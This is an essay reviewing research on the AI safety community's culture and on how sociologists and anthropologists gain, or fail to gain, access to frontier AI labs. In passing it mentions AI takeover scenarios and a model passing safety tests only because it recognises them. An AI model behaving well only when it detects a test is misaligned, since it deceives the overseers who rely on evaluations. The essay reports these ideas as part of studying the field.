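At UC Santa Cruz (2025), Ahmed asked how artificial general intelligence had gone from a niche thought experiment to something policymakers treat as inevitable. One answer is field-building, and another is that AI got much better. Ahmed told Overthink that many skeptics on the fringes of the community became very concerned when they saw what ChatGPT could do. She considered its public release a marketing stunt, but these people were reacting to a product, and might have done so without any forums or prizes. The two explanations are compatible, since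 a community that had spent years writing about the danger was well placed to advise people who had just started worrying. But the study can't show how much each contributed.

The argument is also weak on funding. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund had paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that the professors saw this as just another grant. She thought they should have looked into the ideology behind it. But if they neither knew nor cared about the ideology, the fund had paid for some research without necessarily gaining any members.

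*A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that funding and research almost never arrived at the same time. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, had received about $1 million in grants but attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. This is evidence against the idea that donors decide what people study, though it may only reflect that AI companies pay their interpretability researchers salaries, which don't show up as grants. The same analysis found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, so the community that Ahmed and colleagues began studying in 2022 had different funders from today's.

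Even a complete account of how people came to believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. Knorr Cetina's detailed description of the habits of particle physicists didn't cast doubt on the existence of particles. Ahmed and colleagues say only that understanding the culture is crucial to evaluating its claims, which is reasonable. Learning that a forecast came from a group of friends who had all read the same books gives a reader a reason to check it, but doesn't show whether it is right.

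### How much of the study was fieldwork

Ahmed and colleagues study a community's culture, but they do not describe their work as an ethnography. In their abstract and introduction, they say they will analyze the community's "landscape" through the four sites, and they mention neither interviews nor observation.

Ahmed did interview people in the field. She told Overthink that most of them were very earnest, and that not all considered themselves effective altruists or longtermists. She also mentioned a study in which her team had asked people what it means to work on alignment. That study was probably separate from the four-site study, since a notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy announced a talk by Ahmed on two collaborations, one about the epistemic culture of AI safety and the other about the work practices of people in alignment. The four-site study therefore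 seems to rest mainly on public text, read by someone who had known members of the community for years.

Public text is useful for studying this community because anyone can check it, and members argue online far more openly than companies do in their blog posts. But a forum doesn't record who stopped posting or what members say privately about a famous colleague's forecast, and it overrepresents people who like writing long posts.

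The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on power in AI. One of the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that several papers had been hard to publish because earlier reviewers thought them too negative or too quick to generalize. The editors saw this as pressure not to criticize the computing community. That may be right, but some of the papers may also have generalized too quickly. It's also a little awkward that a study of a community that publishes outside normal peer review was itself reviewed by sympathetic fellow contributors.

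Fieldwork in the AI safety community is scarce and small in scale. *The Seeker's Game*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest. It is based on formal interviews with fewer than ten people in Berkeley's effective altruism scene, most of them involved in alignment, and casual conversations with about 30, with notes written up afterwards. The published vignettes draw on the experiences of about ten people, all of whom consented to the final text. Some vignettes were chosen because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, so they show what life in the community can be like but not how common any experience is.

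Jõemaa interviewed five members of online alignment communities for a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape*, and compared their concerns with the opinions of the field's leading figures. Journalists have probably spent more time in these circles than academics. The journalist Jasmine Sun described her reporting to Zershaaneh Qureshi as an "anthropology of disruption".

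### Views from within the field

The study received little attention on LessWrong, one of the community's main forums. Someone posted the abstract and introduction, and the post drew three comments, none about the study's argument. One reader complained that the text was hard to read and never stated its main point, and the poster replied that it wasn't their paper.

Some of the study's criticism was already familiar inside the community. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published on the news site Transformer, describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, without academia's drawbacks but perhaps also without some of its strengths. Several people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* also called insularity one of the field's mistakes.

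In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie (2026) of Lancaster University proposes eight principles for safety research, meant to close the gaps between ordinary AI research practice and what alignment research needs. Navaie asks what evidence a claim should need before anyone relies on it, whereas Ahmed and colleagues mostly ask how people in the field came to their beliefs.

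Navaie thinks safety researchers need stricter standards than other AI researchers because their claims are harder to prove. An engineer can show that a model writes good code by having it write some, but a safety researcher has to show that a model won't do something terrible, even in situations nobody has tested. The model might also behave well in a test only because it recognizes the test. When a model passes 99.9% of safety tests, the researcher learns more from the few failures than from the overall score.

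Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine papers seriously discussed their limitations or remaining risks, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one met the standard for transparency, and one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent check of its central claim, whether a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system. Navaie calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8% for the share of papers that cite such a check, and concludes that the practice can't be common in the field.

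That conclusion is probably right, but it may not be specific to AI safety. Other teams usually replicate a paper after it is published, so a new paper in almost any field can rarely cite a replication of its results. An outside audit before publication is more feasible, but Navaie didn't check how often papers elsewhere in machine learning have one. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way.

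### Interviews by insiders

Members of the community have also interviewed each other, and they report much more disagreement than the four-site study might suggest. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR AI. McLean chose interviews, believing that many opinions in the field are never written down and come up only in lunchtime conversations at labs and shared offices. If so, a study of public text would miss some of the disagreement.

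McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and what the community could do to prevent one and what mistakes it had made. Seven people accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, while four expected something quite different. Not every topic came up in every interview, so McLean warns against assuming that the rest held the opposite view.

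McLean concluded that the field was more split on important questions than outsiders might infer. But McLean had chosen participants partly for their diverse opinions, which made disagreement more likely. The sample was still too narrow in some ways. Several participants criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential safety organization, but nobody from it was available to participate. Everyone McLean asked already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

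The disagreements are also compatible with a shared epistemic culture, since particle physicists share one and still disagree about particles. McLean asked people for their "modal guess" about human-level AI, a 60% or 90% confidence interval on its date, and their best estimate of the probability of catastrophe. He asked them to answer from their own "inside view" and not defer to anyone else. Most participants apparently did not find these strange questions to ask about the future of humanity, though a historian or a trade unionist might. Some did think the definition of human-level AI was dumb.

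Participants' answers about the field's mistakes are better evidence against a single culture, because some concern how the field should reason. Some participants thought the field relied too much on theoretical arguments, and others thought people didn't think independently enough. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, the LessWrong version of McLean's report, thought the list sounded like two halves of the community complaining about each other, with one half wanting the field to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme, and the other wanting more independence from the leading AI companies and more attention to policy. Later researchers have often accepted the simpler picture of a single culture, and some cite Ahmed and colleagues as critics of the field's "ideological homogeneity".

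Interviewers and subjects in this field know each other well. Adam Gleave, one of the 17, runs FAR AI, the organization that published the results. Another, David Krueger, later co-wrote the study of 25 AI researchers by Field and colleagues. McLean quotes many participants by name, unlike most researchers who interview practitioners. People probably explain their views more freely to someone who knows the jargon, but they may be less frank about colleagues when they will be quoted by name.

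Some insiders have used interviews to recruit people. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* draws on interviews with 97 AI researchers, conducted in February and March 2022 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewer later tried to identify which conversations had lasting effects on the researchers' interest in alignment. Interviewers usually worry about influencing participants, but this study measured that influence as one of its outcomes. The conversations combined recruitment with the production of knowledge, which is the mechanism Ahmed and colleagues describe. The study is better evidence for their argument than a job board, because the interviewer says what the conversations were meant to achieve.

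A survey by the technology company AE Studio is a milder case. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, the company donated $40 to AI safety organizations for each eligible respondent, an incentive that presumably appealed most to people who already supported the cause. The donations it lists total $3,720, which would mean 93 eligible respondents.

### What the field thinks of research on people

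Safety researchers seldom study people. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

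The gap between the two fields comes partly from how Silva defined them. Silva put each paper into a single category and counted research on discrimination, privacy loss and similar harms as ethics. Researchers often study such harms by talking to the people affected, so the safety total leaves out some of the papers most likely to involve participants. The ten conferences also don't include the main ones on human-computer interaction, where research with participants is routine. A paper that relies on automated metrics may still include a small experiment with people that its abstract doesn't mention.

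In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics why research with human participants is rare in their field. They surveyed 93 people, then interviewed 17 of them. Of those surveyed, 32 did technical research, 26 did sociotechnical research (on AI and society together), 25 worked on governance, and 10 did normative work such as ethics.

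Almost all respondents saw some value in research on people. They agreed that the field needed more evidence of how AI affects people, and many technical researchers criticized their own colleagues for reducing complicated harms to a single number. The main barriers were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Some respondents doubted the methods' validity or didn't know how to use them, and others described tensions with their mentors or institutions. Technical researchers tended to value research on people less and to collaborate less with other disciplines.

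These respondents were probably more open to research with people than the field as a whole. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through an interdisciplinary conference, and they acknowledge that people who agreed to an interview were likely already interested in the subject. Ten of the 17 interviewees had some experience with this kind of research. If even this group found it hard, technical researchers who have never run an interview are unlikely to start.

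Both studies concern people who use AI or live with its effects. Bo and colleagues' sample reveals little about the people who build it, since only one of their 17 interviewees worked in industry. The four-site study has a similar gap. Some members of the AI safety community who work at frontier labs post on the forums, so a reader can learn which risks worry them and which arguments they find convincing, but not whether anyone at the lab acted on those worries. A safety researcher may publish an argument for delaying a type of model while colleagues prepare to release one, and the forum posts would be the same whether or not the release went ahead. Field and colleagues interviewed current and former staff of frontier labs, but the interviewers heard about decisions only afterwards and from one side.

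## Studying up: research on people more powerful than the researcher

A researcher who wanted to watch a frontier lab decide whether to release a model would need permission from a company that has lawyers, a press office and little to gain by agreeing. Anthropologists have argued about this kind of problem since 1972, when Laura Nader of the University of California, Berkeley, published "Up the Anthropologist". The essay called for *studying up*, or social research on people and institutions more powerful than the researcher. Anthropologists had mostly studied colonized peoples and the poor, who could seldom refuse.

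### Nader's argument

Her main argument has five steps:

1. A small number of people in governments and large companies make decisions that shape the lives of very many others.
2. Those others can't influence the decisions, or protect themselves, unless they know how the organizations work.
3. Social scientists know far more about the poor than about these organizations.
4. Research on the poor alone also produces bad explanations, because part of what explains a poor neighborhood is the behavior of the banks, landlords and city agencies that deal with it.
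5. Social scientists should therefore study powerful people and institutions too.

Step 4 doesn't depend on the reader caring about democracy. Nader suggested that researchers who ask why some people are poor should also ask why others are so rich. She thought they should keep studying the poor, and look up, down or sideways depending on the question. She also hoped that indignation about powerful institutions would energize students, though that wouldn't make their findings more reliable.

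The second step is weaker than it looks. People may need to know how an insurance company rejects claims before they can challenge the company, but knowing this doesn't give them any power over it. The company can also read published research, and may have more staff to do so.

Nader considered several objections, including the difficulty of access. She granted that powerful people are busy and scattered, don't want anyone to study them, and can be dangerous to study, but replied that anthropologists had overcome similar difficulties all over the world. Her reply is only partly convincing, because villagers who disliked an anthropologist usually had no security guards or lawyers to stop the research. Nader herself wondered whether fieldwork depended on the anthropologist having more power than the people under study. If it does, experience in villages is a poor guide to studying companies.

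Some of Nader's colleagues worried about deceiving or betraying the people who let them in. Nader thought they were confusing private life with public business. Unlike a family, an agency that regulates insurance acts on behalf of everyone who buys it.

The objection about method was that anthropologists prize participant observation, in which they live or work alongside a group for a long time, and that they can't easily do this in a boardroom. Nader answered that they should choose methods to suit the question, and that interviews, documents and memoirs could replace participant observation where it was impossible.

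### Ethics when participants have lawyers

*How to think about people who don't want to be studied* points out that anthropologists developed much of their research ethics to protect people with relatively little power. Anthropologists ask for consent, avoid harm and disguise identities, all of which become more complicated in a company.

A company and its employees can disagree about whether to take part in a study. Under American federal research rules, a human subject is a living individual, so a company can't claim a subject's right to refuse. It can still refuse the researcher entry and threaten staff who talk. Conversely, when a manager welcomes a researcher, employees may feel they have to take part. A researcher inside a company therefore needs the company's permission to be there and each employee's free agreement to participate.

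Good research cannot avoid all harm to its participants. If an ethnographer reports that a vice president ignored a warning, and the vice president loses a promotion as a result, the study has harmed a participant. But a rule against such harm would prevent researchers from ever reporting misconduct. It seems reasonable to protect people's private lives and still describe accurately how they used their authority. If the ethnographer promised the vice president confidentiality, however, the promise should hold even though the vice president is powerful. Researchers should therefore consider what confidentiality would prevent them from reporting before they promise it.

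Disguising a company's identity protects the company as well as its junior engineers. Regulators can't follow up on a problem at an unnamed firm, and other researchers can't check whether the account is true. Scheuerman (2024), in *In the Walled Garden*, accepts these limits as often necessary for learning anything at all. The paper reflects on five years of research on and within technology companies, including three studies with 86 participants and more than 400 hours of interviews and observation.

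Power is also relative. A software engineer may earn several times a researcher's salary and still be easy to fire. Warehouse workers have much less protection. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes 16 Amazon warehouse workers only as a group so that nobody can recognize them. The workers had explained the "tricks" they used to cope with Amazon's productivity tracking. The researchers worried that Amazon might read the paper and block these tricks, but judged this unlikely because most of the tricks also helped keep productivity high. They may be right, but the workers would be the ones harmed if they are wrong.

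### Research without entry

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did fieldwork among scientists at a nuclear weapons laboratory. In "Studying Up Revisited" (1997), he argued that participant observation doesn't work well with powerful groups, because they control access. He proposed *polymorphous engagement* instead, in which a researcher meets members of a group at many scattered sites, sometimes online, and combines this with interviews, official documents, newspapers and social events. Souleles, in *How to study people who do not want to be studied*, jokes that anthropologists are horrified by the idea of reconsidering participant observation.

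Cheon and Erickson used this approach to study Amazon. For a year from September 2020, Cheon spent two to three hours a week reading three online communities run by warehouse workers. She then read them for at least 20 hours a week during two further periods of about two months each. She also read union newsletters, visited a union event and interviewed workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states. Many people she approached cited non-disclosure agreements or suspected that she worked for Amazon.

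The researchers learned from these sources how the tracking system looks to workers. Scanners automatically count the items a worker picks or packs, but managers enter some other tasks by hand, which several workers had to find out for themselves. Workers online said new pickers were expected to pick more than 200 items an hour, and 420 in busy seasons. The researchers couldn't learn how managers had set those numbers because they interviewed no managers. They write that a partnership with Amazon would have constrained their results, and perhaps it would, but it might also have let them ask managers about the numbers.

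Using many kinds of sources helps only if they are independent. A press release, a conference talk and an engineer's account may all agree because the speaker and the engineer both read the press release.

Nick Seaver adapted Gusterson's approach to study the people who build music recommendation systems. He told Jerzak (2023) that companies have little incentive to let outside researchers in, so he began at the conferences their engineers attended. In "Algorithms as Culture" (2017), he calls his approach "scavenging". He compared informal conversations with press releases and engineers' social media posts. Some interviewees kept to the company line for several interviews before they spoke freely.

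Seaver also thinks that closed meetings, reluctant interviewees and non-disclosure agreements are "part of the field, not simply barriers around it". He therefore advises researchers to think about the *texture of access*, the nature of the access they are given or find for themselves, and to keep notes on how they got each piece of information. It is useful to record, for example, that engineers talk happily about one product but call a lawyer when asked about another.

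When Scheuerman tried to reach the customers of AI companies, employees mostly declined to make introductions, saying that they had to protect their customers. But Scheuerman also learned that the companies often didn't track how customers used their services, partly because of privacy concerns, so the people who built the models largely didn't know what they were used for. This is more informative than a simple refusal or an unanswered email. A company may ignore an email because it has something to hide, because it guards its trade secrets, or because the recipient was away, and the researcher can't tell which.

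### Studying up in algorithm research

Algorithm researchers have used Nader's phrase "studying up" more to choose research questions than to gain access to organizations. In *Studying Up* (2020), Chelsea Barabas and colleagues discuss software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Fairness researchers usually examine whether such scores are equally accurate for different racial groups. Barabas and colleagues instead applied the technique to judges, scoring the risk that a judge would set unaffordable bail without due process. Researchers can do this kind of work using court records, without any judge's permission.

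Milagros Miceli, Julian Posada and Tianling Yang (2022) make a similar proposal for training data in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*. When image labels are biased, researchers often look for prejudice in the labelers. Miceli and colleagues would also examine who wrote the instructions, what the work paid and whether a worker was free to question a client. This fits Nader's fourth step, because a study of the labelers alone might blame them for decisions the client made.

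Changing the research question still leaves the problem of access. Researchers can learn what judges did from court records, but a company's reasons for its labeling instructions may exist only in internal messages. Scheuerman tried to interview data labelers who worked under contract for a large technology company, with help from colleagues there. The company said this was impossible because the labelers' contracts prohibited contacting them individually or collecting information about them. Scheuerman turned instead to freelancers and a smaller company that produces data.

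### What companies ask in return

Companies that do let researchers in set terms, and these can affect a study long before anyone writes it up.

The most common is a *non-disclosure agreement*, a contract not to reveal confidential information. Employees have usually signed one already and may be unsure what it covers. When Scheuerman first emailed potential participants, they discussed among themselves whether it was safe to talk unless Scheuerman signed one too. Signing would have shifted some of the legal risk away from them but made publication harder. Scheuerman has signed several such agreements to work inside companies. In one case, Scheuerman published with the help of the company's staff, and the company later withdrew access to the data. In another, Scheuerman finished a study of how people at a company thought about identity in computer vision but didn't have permission to publish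 it.

Companies may also review research, both before it starts and before publication. Lawyers check for liability, an ethics panel applies the company's standards, and communications staff look for trade secrets and bad publicity. Scheuerman and colleagues planned a laboratory study of content moderators' physical reactions to the material they had to view. The company that was to provide the moderators refused because the results might expose it to legal claims and a leak would be damaging. It approved interviews, surveys and card-sorting exercises instead. The resulting paper would look like a sensible interview study, and readers might not suspect that physical measurements had been planned.

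A *sponsor* is an insider who vouches for the researcher. Sponsors and other personal contacts worked much better for Scheuerman than public calls for participants, and in one project a company email address helped win people's trust. Some researchers get in by taking a job, but their access can still be limited. For *A Cross-Company Ethnographic Study on Software Teams for DevOps and Microservices* (2022), two students joined three technology companies as interns, and at one of them they couldn't observe meetings.

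The terms vary widely between companies, even within one study. The sociologist Caitlin Petre describes three media organizations in the Tow Center's *A Note on Access*. Gawker, an online publisher, imposed no restrictions beyond individual requests to speak off the record. The New York Times let Petre interview staff but not watch the newsroom. Chartbeat, which sells software for measuring news audiences, allowed observation on condition that Petre kept clients' names and data secret and let the company review quotations and anecdotes. Petre submitted 29 excerpts, and Chartbeat left 24 unchanged, deleted two and cut a line or phrase from three. Petre says that this didn't substantially change the findings, and the company never saw the analysis in advance.

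Access to data can come with similar limits. Cullen, Ellison and Pasquetto (2026), in *Seeing like an API*, interviewed 20 academics who had used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that let researchers examine activity on the company's platforms. CrowdTangle left out accounts with fewer than a certain number of followers, so researchers could study popular accounts much better than obscure ones. Meta has since shut it down.

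### A hypothetical offer

Suppose a sociologist wants to know whether safety staff at a company building large AI models can delay a launch. The company offers the sociologist three months inside. The head of the safety team arranged the visit and will suggest people to interview. The sociologist must sign a non-disclosure agreement covering unreleased products, and the company may veto any quotation.

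In three months, a researcher can follow one dispute from the first objection to the final decision, which almost none of the interview studies could do. But that period may include only one launch, or none, and a company that chooses the dates can choose a quiet quarter. A researcher can learn from one launch how a delay happens, but little about how often delays happen.

The sponsor's position also affects what the sociologist can learn. If the sponsor runs the safety team, its staff will probably speak freely, but product managers may see the sociologist as the team's ally. The sociologist could then learn a lot about the safety team's objections but very little about why managers overruled them. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also knew little about managers' reasons for overruling objections.

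If the sponsor chooses the participants, a lack of complaints means little, since the sponsor may have left out anyone who would complain. But a complaint from someone on the sponsor's list is unusually good evidence, because the company could have picked someone else. The researcher should still ask for a staff directory, or at least ask each participant to suggest a colleague who disagrees with them.

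The non-disclosure agreement could bias the study by making the safety team look weaker than it was. Once the company releases a product, the sociologist can write about the arguments that preceded it. But if safety staff persuade the company to cancel a product, the product stays confidential. The study could therefore describe the team's defeats but not its greatest successes. An expiry date in the agreement would fix this.

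The veto over quotations can distort the findings even if the company rarely uses it. If the sociologist submits 40 quotations, eight of which describe managers ignoring a safety concern, and the company strikes four of those eight, it has still approved 90% of the quotations. But the share describing ignored concerns has fallen from 20% to about 11%. The veto may also have effects that a count of deletions would not show, because employees who know about it may say less and the sociologist may not submit quotations that seem certain to be rejected.

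The sociologist can still paraphrase a deleted quotation if the non-disclosure agreement allows it, but readers then can't use the exact words to judge whether the interpretation is fair.

The offer is probably worth taking if the company has no say over the analysis and the sociologist can keep the field notes. The veto would do less damage if it covered only trade secrets and identifying details, had a deadline, and left the sociologist free to publish the number of cuts, as Petre did. The sociologist should turn the offer down if it includes no right to publish. A paper is still useful with four quotations missing, but Scheuerman's study of identity in computer vision was no use to outside readers.

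### Criticism and sympathy

Researchers who come to criticize may find it harder to get access. Scheuerman met technology workers who assumed that academics, like journalists, wanted a "clickbait headline", and the head of data science at a small AI company complained that academics saw people in business as greedy and soulless. Some people who had agreed to an interview withdrew after a new controversy at their company.

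Scheuerman responded by telling participants that the study aimed to understand their work and wasn't intended to produce publications that would harm them or their companies. People then talked more openly, and some aired grievances. But reassuring participants about their companies is risky, because a researcher doesn't know in advance what the study will find. Promising accuracy and protection for individuals would be safer. This might put off a few more people, but the researcher wouldn't have to choose between reporting an important finding and keeping to an earlier reassurance.

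The objection also applies mainly to research that needs a company's permission. Ali and colleagues interviewed employees about their companies' failings without being invited by those companies, and Cheon and Erickson did not need Amazon's cooperation. A critical researcher may lose the chance to sit in on meetings but can still gather material from many places and sources, as Gusterson recommended.

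Others worry that researchers who gain access will become too fond of the people they study. Developmental Leadership Program's *Anthropology and elites* notes that ethnographers of elites are sometimes accused of this, sometimes rightly, but that those who criticize their hosts may be told that moral judgment isn't their job. At a company, a researcher who hopes to return also has a practical reason to keep the hosts happy, and one who provides services in exchange for access, as Scheuerman did by helping a data company develop training for its workers, has a stake in the relationship. Researchers on the company's payroll are even more exposed to these pressures, and Sedgwick examines their complicity in *Complicit Positioning*.

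Sympathy can also improve the evidence, because people explain their reasons more fully to someone who seems to understand them. The researcher need not sympathize with the whole organization. *Some final thoughts on studying…up? over? sideways?* (Savage Minds, 2011) is by an anthropologist who had studied Michael Bloomberg's administration in New York, where the urban planners' professional ambitions fit uneasily with the mayor's program. A researcher who sympathized with the planners would have had good reason to notice this tension. An ethnographer in an AI company might similarly like the safety team and distrust the executives, which is also a bias, though not one in the company's favor.

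Readers can partly check for both problems. A paper should state who arranged the access, what the company could remove from it and whether the researcher hopes to go back. Findings that run against the researcher's apparent leanings deserve extra weight. Examples include a critic's report that a safety review stopped a launch, or a finding that nobody read the review from a researcher hosted by the company.

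## How far researchers have reached the frontier labs

Academics have interviewed a few people at frontier labs, mostly about the future of AI, but they don't seem to have spent long periods observing a lab from the inside. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They think the fast pace and high stakes at these labs may produce different organizational dynamics than at established technology companies. It is also unclear whether earlier findings about accountability or missing expertise apply to a company building frontier models. Deng and colleagues want more long-term and ethnographic research, but call access to practitioners "a significant constraint".

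### Eleven current and former lab staff

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven current and four former employees of frontier labs. The rest were nine academics, three people from other companies and two from nonprofits. All 11 from frontier labs were research scientists, so the study includes no executives, lawyers or product managers from those labs. The study counts five companies as frontier labs, so the average is about two interviewees per company.

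The researchers don't say which recruitment route led to the lab staff, or how many of the 157 invited people who did not take part worked at labs. Academics may have been just as hard to recruit.

Most of the current lab staff in the study thought that AI could eventually automate AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles, such as the difficulty of recognizing a really original idea before anyone has tested it.

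Every participant from a frontier lab reported regular internal discussions about AI improving itself, which they said their company encouraged. One said that leaders "talk openly" about worries about it and raise them unprompted. By contrast, an academic said that skepticism was part of academic culture, and another participant said that people who raised such scenarios in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

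Participants offered several explanations for the divide. A former lab employee thought people inside labs had seen firsthand how fast AI was improving and how often skeptics had been wrong. Others said that believers were more likely to leave academia for a lab, or that labs had a financial incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. The four former employees could help separate these explanations, since they had seen the same progress but no longer worked there. Their views were mixed, which counts slightly against the idea that seeing progress up close is enough to convince people. But there were only four of them, and some may have left because they disagreed with their colleagues.

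The method may also have exaggerated the divide. Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts, and the sample prompt included the type of organization each participant came from. If the other prompts did the same, Claude had this information when it classified ambiguous answers, though it would have been easy to leave out. The charts are weaker evidence than they appear, but the divide probably doesn't depend on them, since participants on both sides described it in their own words.

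### Opinions about AI and evidence about companies

Lab employees can tell interviewers a lot about what AI researchers think but little about what their employers do. Only two of the study's 14 core questions concerned organizations. One was whether companies would release AI systems or keep them internal if those systems could greatly accelerate AI research. The other was whether participants' colleagues talked about this, and whether they were worried or excited.

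On the first question, 10 of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it depended on things like government intervention or the company's culture. Field and colleagues write in the abstract that 17 of the 25 expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use, but they don't reconcile the two figures. For a past example of a lab holding a model back, they cited OpenAI's own report that it had spent six months on safety work and testing before releasing GPT-4.

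The second question asked about life inside companies, and the interviewers then asked whether the discussions were thought experiments or serious planning. The published answers show that people talk about the risks and that managers approve, but they don't describe any decision that resulted. To learn about such decisions, an interviewer would have to ask when someone last objected to a training run or a release, who heard the objection and what happened next.

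The first question has also become less hypothetical. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI instead reports how many workdays of effort AI agents contribute for each human workday, so the two companies' figures can't be compared. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies publish such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. An interviewer could now ask lab staff what they have handed over to AI and who approved it.

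Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies, which were smaller and focused even less on company conduct. In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers for the research group Epoch AI about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI might be able to do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson gave five researchers a hypothetical scenario in which AI had fully automated that work, then asked what would still slow progress. These are sensible questions for forecasting, but someone who had never worked at a lab could have answered most of them.

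Interviews can give some evidence of how labs behave when researchers ask about it. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) asked whether commercial AI labs involve members of the public in developing their systems. Nine of the 12 interviewees worked in such labs, ranging from start-ups to large companies. One described a project in which members of the public discussed the possible benefits and harms of AI models, but said that it lacked focus and that the company didn't think it had useful impact. The researchers concluded that such projects were informal and often a low priority, and that they gave the public no power over decisions. The interviewees did not represent every major lab, and the interviews ended in January 2023.

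Campaigners have also asked insiders about their companies' conduct. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites interviews with current and former staff of frontier labs. Many of the interviewees did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has opened a survey on risk management to employees of six companies. People who respond to a whistleblowing group are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the survey will show what can go wrong better than how often it does. AIWI has promised not to compare or rank companies, which gives respondents less reason to flatter or punish their employer.

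### Interviews chosen because observation was difficult

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed people who build datasets for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or unsafe output. This work matters a great deal at frontier labs because it helps determine which dangers anyone notices before a release. The researchers explain that they chose interviews over fieldwork because "ethnographic entry is constrained" in these settings. Companies often do red teaming confidentially, and academics usually keep their projects confidential until publication.

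The researchers found potential participants through public datasets and papers, ranked them by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited 76, of whom 22 agreed. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part, compared with 19 of the other 60. Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students, and one was at high school. The search could not find lab employees whose tests had never left the company, so the study is much better evidence about academic red teaming than about the tests that labs run before a release.

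Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also preferred interviews because they could reach participants in eight countries and learn people's reasons, though ethnographers normally ask questions too. To keep participants from idealizing their work in hindsight, the researchers read each person's published papers and dataset descriptions beforehand and asked about specific choices. This is a good method, but at a frontier lab it would apply only to work the lab had published.

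### The search for fieldwork

A December 2026 search of arXiv and the wider web found no sustained academic ethnography, participant observation or anthropological fieldwork inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Such research may still exist, since anthropologists often take years to publish and a researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement might not advertise the work. Foresight Institute's profile of Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Yale, describes a funded study of the researchers and engineers who make large language models, but doesn't name a lab as a field site.

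Researchers have observed language-model development outside the frontier labs. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher spent 12 weeks as a member of a development team, joining its meetings and informal discussions, so participant observation works for this kind of engineering. Qureshi describes how the journalist Jasmine Sun has got close to the labs socially, through parties, conferences and off-the-record interviews, but that isn't the same as watching people work.

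Without fieldwork, outsiders often have to judge a company's habits by its documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also develops models, a score of 75% for having "a strong risk culture" because the company's published safety framework mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. An ethnographer could have checked whether the engineers knew about the framework and followed these practices.

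The search did not cover Chinese labs, and the studies above contain very little about them. Field and colleagues count no Chinese company as a frontier lab. A professor from China told them that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to make money, but this is one person's impression. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which Chinese practitioners were more optimistic than American ones that big data would reduce inequality, but the comparison covered practitioners in general.

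The July 2025 responses in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) cover only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (a Chinese developer also called Z.ai). Asked whether they had a whistleblowing policy covering staff who work on frontier AI, OpenAI linked to a public policy, xAI said it had one that wasn't public, and Zhipu AI chose "Prefer not to answer". By November, the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) also had answers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All of these answers are self-reported.

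### Why the gap exists

Secrecy is the obvious explanation for researchers' limited access to the frontier labs, and there is good evidence that it restricts what staff can say. In an open letter covered by Platformer in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. But labs do admit some outsiders. Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker reported from inside Anthropic for *What Is Claude?*, about its researchers' attempts to understand their own model. That is probably a more comfortable subject for the company than an argument over whether to release a product, so Anthropic might still refuse an anthropologist who wants to attend release meetings.

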